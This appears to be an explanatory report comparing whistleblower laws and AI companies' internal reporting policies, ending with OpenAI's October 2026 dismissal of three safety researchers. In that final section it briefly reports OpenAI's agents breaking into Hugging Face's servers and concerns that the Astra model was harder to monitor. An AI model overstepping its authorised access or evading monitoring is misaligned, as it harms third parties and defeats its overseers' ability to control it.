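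Both statutes protect employees, which makes it harder for contractors to claim protection. Whatever her contract calls her, a contractor who works much like the staff may be able to show that she is legally an employee, because California's test for who counts as an independent contractor is strict. That argument won't help a researcher employed by an outside organisation that tests the model. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such evaluators may see a developer publish only the flattering results, or misrepresent results to a regulator. Although the developer doesn't employ them, it can end their access to the model.

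A paid intern is normally an employee and has the same rights as the engineer if his work concerns these risks. An unpaid intern probably isn't an employee, and neither is a research fellow whose stipend comes from an outside programme. Even a covered intern is easy to punish discreetly, because the company can let his placement end without offering him a job, as happens to plenty of interns who never reported anything.

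### New York and Illinois

New York's original frontier AI law, the RAISE Act of December 2025, had a broader section on retaliation than California's law. It covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They could report activities to the developer or the state's attorney general if those activities might pose an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", in the words of the National Law Review.

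In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* without the earlier whistleblower section. The amended Act replaces the old article with ten sections, none of them about whistleblowers. When it takes effect in January 2027, it will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it won't itself protect an employee who reports that the company failed to do so.

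The deletion does less damage than it might have elsewhere, because New York already has a strong general whistleblower law. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and individuals working as independent contractors, who report a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no threshold of 50 casualties and applies regardless of the reporter's job title. Reporters normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a likely cover-up. A release engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal is probably better protected in New York than in California.

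Illinois did roughly the opposite. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect in January 2027 and copies most of California's whistleblower section, including the definition of a covered employee and the anonymous process with monthly updates. It also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. But it omits California's provisions on legal fees, court orders and the burden of proof. It creates no private right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation, so the section would be hard for anyone to enforce on its own.

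SB 315 makes up for some of this by amending Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue. The amendment forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. The general act also covers good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Illinois therefore protects reports of danger, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does. A lawyer in Chicago would probably start with the general act and use the AI-specific section as support.

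SB 315 exempts covered employees' reports from freedom of information requests, but the exemption cites section 30, which covers something else, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower provisions. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a nervous reporter may not want to rely on that. The duty to comply with a published safety framework also doesn't start until January 2028, so for the first year, an engineer who reports a skipped test may find that the company hasn't yet violated that part of the Act.

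### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states must write into national law, protects a much wider group. It covers employees, contractors and paid or unpaid trainees, whatever their duties, as well as volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which should include many outside evaluators, and colleagues who help someone report.

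Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, appoint an impartial person or department to follow up each report, and meet the directive's seven-day and three-month deadlines for replying to reporters. The directive encourages a reporter to use this channel first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and she doesn't fear retaliation, but she can go straight to a public authority and keep the same protection. The authority also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

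If a reporter suffers harm at work, the law presumes the company was retaliating, and the company has to prove it had another good reason. This is easier for her than California's test, since she doesn't first have to show that her report contributed to the decision. She is also entitled to compensation and to protection while the case is pending, in the form national law provides.

The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, not dangers in general. Until recently, this left out much of AI safety. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), the protections extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act only from 2 August 2026. Before then, a whistleblower had to fit her concern under an older heading such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, including with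 adversarial tests, so skipping a cyberattack test may well be a breach. The directive still doesn't cover dangers that the Act's duties don't address.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool through which insiders can anonymously report suspected breaches to its AI Office. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the tool is one of the few official channels anywhere whose recipient specialises in AI. Under the directive, a report to an EU body carries the same protection as one to a national authority. For the tool's first eight months, however, people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act lacked the directive's protection and had to rely mainly on their anonymity.

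Anyone with evidence can write to the AI Office, but the right not to be fired comes from a member state's employment law. An engineer in San Francisco could tell the office about a model her company sells in Europe. If the company found out and dismissed her, European law would probably do little to protect her, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports.

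### The United Kingdom

British law has protected some reports of danger since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added the relevant sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the wrongs on the statutory list. Besides lawbreaking, the list includes danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger doesn't have to be illegal or threaten more than one person.

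However, the danger has to be present, past or "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a different wrong on the list, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as meaning probable, or more probable than not. This test suits AI safety poorly, because people in the field often worry about a small chance of an enormous harm. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who believed that a model had a 2% chance of enabling a lethal attack might have a good reason to speak and still fail the test. She would have a better chance of protection if she could report that the company had breached a legal obligation.

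A worker in Britain has the most freedom when she reports to her employer or asks a lawyer for advice. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. The list is built around existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data and the Health and Safety Executive for workplace safety. Britain has no general AI regulator, so there is no obvious official body to tell about a dangerous model.

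The Act covers employees, agency workers, many contractors and some trainees, but not people who are genuinely self-employed. Protection against dismissal starts on the first day of the job. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation, and someone who is dismissed can ask it within seven days to keep her contract and pay going until the hearing. Unlike the EU, Britain has no general requirement for companies to run a reporting channel.

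### The proposed federal law in the United States

American federal law already helps staff who can describe a danger as fraud on investors and report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that informants can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million, but that the commission's payouts fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The Department of Justice also runs a pilot award scheme for reports of corporate crime. It pays only for misconduct the department doesn't already know about, so employees have a reason to contact the department before their company does.

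The Dodd-Frank Act, the main law behind the commission's programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have already reported to the commission, as the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An engineer who tells her manager first, as most companies ask, doesn't yet qualify. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect staff who report fraud internally, but only at public companies and their subsidiaries and contractors.

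In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, proposed a more direct solution, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies who report violations of federal law connected with AI, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security weaknesses that could let others acquire the technology. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could force her into arbitration or make her waive these rights.

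The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

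Gitau and colleagues, in an analysis published by AIWI, support the bill but want it widened. Their most convincing objection is to the phrase about failing to "appropriately respond". A reporter would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could call almost any response appropriate. An engineer who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it may also be unable to show that the company failed to respond, because nobody has yet had time to. That would leave the people who report soonest exposed, though a defender of the phrase could say that it gives companies a fair chance to fix problems.

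They would also extend the bill to cover outside evaluators and reports of violations of state AI laws. As drafted, the federal bill would not protect someone who told California's attorney general that a company had breached SB 53, unless the conduct also fell into one of the bill's own categories.

Gitau and colleagues also propose changes that concern how AI companies pay and hire. Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, and courts haven't settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. Many researchers also hold visas tied to their employer, so losing the job can mean leaving the country long before a court hears the case. The changes would count the loss of an equity award as lost pay and treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation. They seem well worth making, because double back pay is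 a poor remedy for someone who has had to leave the country.

The proposed penalties are harder to judge. They include fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately. These would get managers' attention, but might also make them afraid to give an honest performance review to anyone who has filed a report.

The case for a narrower law is that "danger" is vague. Researchers at AI companies argue about risk every week, and nearly any disputed launch could lead to a protected report. An employee who expects to lose his job could file one to protect himself. Debevoise, which advises employers, adds that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the context for the company's decision. Congress could limit the bill to lawbreaking, or borrow California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Either change would give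 companies more certainty, but the first would again leave out employees who report dangers that break no law, and the second would exclude an engineer whose model helps hackers but does less harm than the threshold. The bill already requires an employee to show a reasonable belief in a specific danger, and it protects her only if she tells officials or people inside the company. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't made them wait for a catastrophe.

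Congress could also reduce existing protection. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The bill's final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower sections survive, and staff in California would be worse off if Congress removed those sections without first replacing them with something comparable.

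### The laws compared

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the Act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act | Court orders, legal fees, heavy burden of proof on the company |
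| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, a civil penalty, legal fees |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
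| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same group as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53, plus the state's emergency agency | None of its own |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Violations of law, including SB 315 from January 2027; substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | A lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages |
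| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, trainees, applicants, former staff, suppliers' workers | Breaches of listed EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, in any order | Presumption of retaliation, compensation, interim protection |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers, many contractors, some trainees | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, likely danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer, a lawyer, prescribed persons; others under strict conditions | Uncapped compensation, interim relief |
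| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law, poorly handled dangers, security weaknesses | Supervisors, regulators, the attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

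## What do AI companies' own policies promise?

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. It could protect interns as well as safety staff, and accept reports of any serious danger, not only dangers that might kill more than 50 people. Such a promise would help employees the law doesn't cover, if they can trust the company to keep it.

The engineer's two cases suggest what to look for in a policy. The skipped test breached the company's safety framework, so the policy should cover such breaches. It should also cover dangers that break no rule, because the people who wrote the framework won't have thought of everything. If a senior leader waived the test, she needs to be able to report it to someone who doesn't answer to that leader. She also needs a way to raise a worry about a colleague who may need help, like the teammate copying folders.

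OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough for an outsider to check most of this. The evidence for the other companies comes mainly from codes of conduct and survey answers, which are less reliable.

### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It replaced the policy with a 13-page version in January 2026.

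The biggest change concerns dangers that break no rule. In 2024 OpenAI's policy was to investigate alleged misconduct, but it classed product launches as "business or policy decisions" and referred concerns about a launch to the teams that oversaw the subject. If an engineer reported that a model was too dangerous to release, her report could have gone to the people releasing it. The 2026 version adds a category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a minimum number of casualties or a breach of any rule.

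Under the 2024 version, the skipped test would probably have counted as misconduct, because the examples of misconduct included violations of company policies on the safe development and testing of AI. In 2026 OpenAI narrowed this example to intentional violations. If somebody skipped the test by mistake, the engineer's report now counts as a safety concern, which gets a review with no deadline instead of an investigation.

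OpenAI also wants staff to try ordinary discussion before they escalate a safety concern. It asks anyone who dislikes a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for a company whose researchers argue about risk all the time. But a junior engineer seldom knows how senior people reached a decision, and she may give them the benefit of the doubt when she shouldn't. Under the policy, she can still go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line, OpenAI's hotline, at any time.

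In 2024 staff could report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline. The 2026 version of the policy adds the compliance team, which now runs the hotline, and the company's security investigators. Compliance can take a safety concern to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy doesn't give the engineer a way to take a concern to the board committee herself.

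The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the hotline anonymously. The 2026 version has no such ban. OpenAI instead states that it can't access the metadata that would identify the person. A technical barrier probably protects better against a curious investigator than a rule does, but it can't hide clues in the report itself. OpenAI could easily restore the old sentence.

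If someone gives their name when reporting a concern, OpenAI promises to share it only with those who need to know. In the European Union, it also promises to get the person's explicit consent before revealing it to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure.

**Investigation and conflicts of interest.** Before assigning a misconduct report, OpenAI checks that the team handling it has no conflict of interest. The investigator later takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The policy doesn't specify who that is when the accused person is an executive. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is, but it doesn't have to. The process for safety concerns includes no conflict check. If a senior leader waived a safety test, an engineer who reports it depends on Compliance to take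 the concern to someone above that leader.

OpenAI also dropped its 2024 request that staff not conduct their own investigations. That probably helps the engineer, who might otherwise have worried that checking a second log file counted as investigating.

The 2024 policy already protected people from retaliation even when their concerns turned out to be unsubstantiated. The new version defines retaliation and extends protection to those who help a colleague report or who refuse to take part in misconduct. Investigators may contact the person who reported 30 to 45 days after closing a case to ask about retaliation. This check appears only in the process for misconduct, although someone who objected to a launch would surely benefit from it too.

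In 2024 OpenAI expected managers to "actively spot and raise concerns". It now expects them to listen, take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. The duty to escalate makes it harder for a manager to hold back a report, but the policy sets no deadline. Managers also no longer have an explicit duty to look for problems.

**Reports outside the company.** The 2024 version said only that OpenAI didn't prohibit reports to government agencies. Staff are now "always free" to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI names Congress as one such authority and notes that California's attorney general takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. It doesn't list journalists. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it still distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets.

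The policy offers much less to someone worried about a colleague. It doesn't count "purely interpersonal issues" as misconduct unless they involve a violation, although it encourages staff who are unsure to report anyway. The engineer could report her teammate for copying internal files, and security investigators would probably take the case, but the policy doesn't direct her to anyone whose job is to help him.

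### An outside evaluation

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, which supports AI insiders, evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and gave a first view of its replacement. It compared the 2024 text with the EU directive and with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. The reviewers included an employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had suffered retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on ISO's whistleblowing standard.

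AIWI credited OpenAI with publishing the policy, covering contractors and offering a hotline that allowed anonymous conversation. It also found seven weaknesses that it thought would deter well-informed insiders. The most important is probably the role of the legal team, whose duty is to the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same criticism, noting that these lawyers would also have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI found no sign that the board oversaw the system or that anyone monitored how well it worked. OpenAI hadn't committed to giving feedback to people who report concerns, or explained who could learn their names. It was also unclear what would trigger an independent investigation, or whether a court would enforce the protections.

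AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company, which said it had already started revising its policy. By AIWI's preliminary count, the 2026 policy "significantly or partially" addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the new deadlines. The praise for the deadlines is slightly generous, because OpenAI promises them only for misconduct.

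Some of the old problems remain in OpenAI's policy. AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the legal team and senior executives, and the policy offers no way to appeal an outcome. It also omits several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy, but an employee deciding whether to report has little besides the text to go on.

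OpenAI's hotline appears to be open to more people than the anonymous process in California's law, which is reserved for certain safety staff. OpenAI's policy lets all personnel use the hotline and explicitly includes interns. The release engineer who found the missing test by accident could use it without first proving that her job included dealing with risk.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not public. Staff can report under the published policy, and outside research partners seem to be able to as well, although AIWI wanted Anthropic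 to clarify which partners.

Under the December version, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial hotline. Their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, except that reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. This was awkward because the officer is also responsible for carrying out the RSP and approves decisions to develop or release models, so many reports that Anthropic had broken the RSP would have been at least partly about the officer's own work.

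Anthropic has since changed this with a revision, posted in March 2026, that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. The informal route should help junior staff in particular, since the engineer could ask whether a skipped test counts as a violation before she accuses anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in 2026, also commits the company to offering a choice of recipients for reports, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

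These safeguards are clearer than OpenAI's, and the board also gets quarterly updates on every report of noncompliance, whether or not investigators substantiated it. But the RSP doesn't require the board member to come from outside management. It also has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decision on risk assessments together with the officer.

Two other commitments in the RSP make reporting easier. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause exists. It also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

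The policy's main weakness is its scope. The RSP's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks come under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. An engineer at Anthropic who found that nobody had run a required cyberattack test might therefore have discovered a breach of the law that the published reporting policy doesn't cover. SB 53 requires Anthropic to give covered staff an anonymous channel for reporting such a breach, but the engineer would have to look for it in internal documents. The company also has a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, which is a reasonable place to raise a danger that breaks no rule but a poor place to accuse a manager.

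Nor does the published policy deal with worries about a colleague, unless he has helped to break the RSP.

### What other companies publish, and what they told a survey

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, read what companies had published about whistleblowing and asked them to fill in a questionnaire about their policies. The published material and the questionnaire answers sometimes differ.

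Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and linked to Google's general code of conduct. The institute reviewed the code and concluded that DeepMind had no public-facing policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. He may have meant DeepMind's fairly forthcoming answers to the institute's questionnaire. DeepMind said there that its policy covered breaches of its safety framework, pressure on staff to suppress concerns, and credible safety concerns even where no specific policy was violated. Outsiders can't check these answers against Google's internal policies, though its staff presumably can.

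xAI reported offering less. It selected only violations of law from the five kinds of concern in the questionnaire. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it protected outside disclosures only if they went to a competent regulator. The company had publicly stated that staff could tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An xAI engineer who found a skipped test might have had no protection under company policy unless skipping it was illegal.

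Of the five American companies, only Meta didn't answer the survey. Its code of conduct sets out reporting channels, describes how investigations work and forbids retaliation. It also refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute couldn't find a public copy. The institute didn't assess Microsoft. Microsoft's safety framework directs staff with concerns to the company's existing channels, which leaves open how the people running those channels would handle a disagreement about a model's dangers.

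OpenAI's answers can be used to test the survey, because the policy they described was public. OpenAI said the policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken. But under AI safety, the October 2024 text it linked to listed only violations, and it treated an objection to a launch as a concern about a business decision. When asked about disclosures to outsiders, such as journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI also claimed full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

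OpenAI may have been describing its practice, or reading its policy generously. Either way, the mismatch is a reason to give less weight to answers from companies whose policies outsiders can't read. All four companies that answered the question about the independence of investigations chose the most favourable option, claiming that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. That may be true at all four, but companies have an incentive to choose that answer.

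A later edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies on governance and accountability in July 2026. One company received a B, the highest grade, and four received Fs. Each grade combines four indicators, so it doesn't measure the whistleblowing policy alone.

### The policies compared

The table keeps published documents apart from survey answers. Microsoft is missing because neither kind of evidence is detailed enough to fill a row.

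| Company and evidence | Danger that breaks no law | Breach of the company's safety framework | Report against a senior leader | Colleague who may need help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, published policy, October 2024 | Goes to the team that oversees the subject | Probably, as misconduct | No separate route | No route to help |
| OpenAI, published policy, January 2026 | Yes, with a review but no formal investigation | Yes | Conflict check for misconduct only; no separate route | No route to help |
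| Anthropic, published policy, December 2025 (revised March 2026), and RSP, 2026 | Only if it breaches the RSP | Yes for the RSP; unclear for the Frontier Compliance Framework | A board member receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| Anthropic, survey answers, late 2025 | Yes | Yes | Staff can investigate senior management | No question on this |
| Google DeepMind, survey answers, late 2025 | Yes | Yes | Staff can investigate senior management | No question on this |
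| xAI, survey answers, late 2025 | No | Not unless it is illegal | Staff can investigate senior management | No question on this |
| Meta, code of conduct, as of late 2025 | Unclear; whistleblower policy not public | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column has the fewest entries, probably because these policies grew out of hotlines for fraud and harassment, which exist to catch wrongdoing. Companies may well cover a colleague's wellbeing elsewhere, in a health programme or HR guidance. But an engineer who reads only the whistleblowing policy learns how to report her teammate for taking files, not how to get him help.

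### The "Publish Your Policies" campaign

Some of this information became public during a campaign that AIWI launched in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. In *AI Companies*, AIWI demanded that AI companies publish their complete whistleblowing policies, including whom they protect, what staff can report and how investigations work. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

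The campaign ranks companies by transparency. A company is at level 0 if it discloses only that it has a policy, at level 1 if it publishes the policy, and at level 2 if it also publishes evidence of how well the system works. AIWI makes clear that a company with a bad policy could still score well, because the scale measures only transparency.

AIWI's best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that they contain procedures and guarantees, which are of no use to a competitor. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro all publish theirs. Critics and opposing lawyers will quote a published policy's promises back to the company, which is some risk for the company but also much of the benefit for staff.

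One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about it but wouldn't name the company, because he was still trying to work with it in private. He said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. AIWI had also contacted the company's employees to ask whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, and an employer might object to that more than to a public appeal. Only Koch's side is public, so it's hard to judge what the company was objecting to. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

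Anthropic published its policy about five months after the launch, and OpenAI's longer version followed in January. The Information's headline, "OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy", suggests that competition between the two may have helped. It is hard to tell how much AIWI contributed. OpenAI had begun its revision before it received AIWI's evaluation. AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but California's law, which requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, took effect two weeks later. Anthropic still went beyond the law, which doesn't require developers to publish their policies.

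Both companies have been less supportive of whistleblower protections that would be required by law. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws that included such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported one such law, SB 53.

In December 2025, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had still published either none of their whistleblowing policies or only fragments.

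### Can staff hold a company to its policy?

An employee may not be able to enforce a promise that a company has published. AIWI warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless the company says so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. OpenAI forbids retaliation but doesn't say in its policy that an employee could sue over it. If the whistleblower statutes don't cover the engineer, she would rely largely on the company's concern for its reputation.

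AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious, which is good advice. Some of its evidence about the danger of internal channels is weaker than it looks. It cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, including three-quarters of successful whistleblowers in Securities and Exchange Commission figures that AIWI also cites. A company also can't easily punish someone for a report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. The 90% figure would therefore be high even if internal reporting were fairly safe, and it doesn't measure the risk to any one person who reports.

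Staff will also judge a policy by how the company treats their colleagues. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) recounts making this case against OpenAI with two co-authors after the company fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which all three dispute.

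## Where does raising a concern end and leaking begin?

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to someone outside the company. An email that warns an outside expert about a danger, and includes a detail the sender had no permission to share, is both a leak and a report of a safety concern. OpenAI's written policy protects staff who raise concerns in good faith, but the company treats revealing trade secrets as a separate matter. This puts staff whose jobs include talking to outside experts in an awkward position, including two of the three researchers OpenAI fired.

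### The October 2026 dismissals

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Two events matter to the dispute. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. On September 12, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

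The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story named neither the researchers nor the organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The newspaper later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

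A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a different explanation for each of them.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak replied. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

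Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Researchers can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but some new designs could make this impossible. Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people supported it. He also checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Tahir (2026), in *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, he said OpenAI had dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported his own explanation, which was that the company had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

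Wang's case doesn't involve an outside organisation. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account because she was helping with recruiting. When that work ended, she asked IT to remove her access, but IT never did. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. By her account, she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

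All three deny being the source for The Information's article and say they don't know who was. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. It also reported a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

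### What is still secret

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, which rules each of them broke or when its investigation began. A single statement about three people makes it easy to assume that each did the worst thing any of them did. Wang says nobody accused her of telling an outsider anything.

OpenAI may have decent reasons for giving so little detail. Describing a leaked secret can leak it again, and publishing accusations against former staff risks a lawsuit and damages their careers. But this leaves the public with only one detailed account. OpenAI could check some of the claims in it, such as those about Wang's requests to IT, against its own records, but has disputed the account only in general terms. That counts somewhat in the researchers' favour, though not by much, because the letter could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the conduct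 that OpenAI considered most serious. The researchers may not know which conduct that was.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI's general policy on sensitive information may have been clear while its rules for working with METR were not. An employee could know that he must not share confidential information without authorisation and still not know whether his job as METR's contact authorised him to send a particular message.

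No lawsuit by the three and no board review of the dismissals appears to have become public by early December.

### New rules for outside evaluators

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, but it didn't. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a programme with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. If OpenAI wanted to punish people simply for dealing with METR, it probably wouldn't have invited METR back to do this.

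The assessors' access is narrower than Altman promised, though, especially to staff. OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to speak with them. If anyone else contacts Apollo, its team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Huo in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

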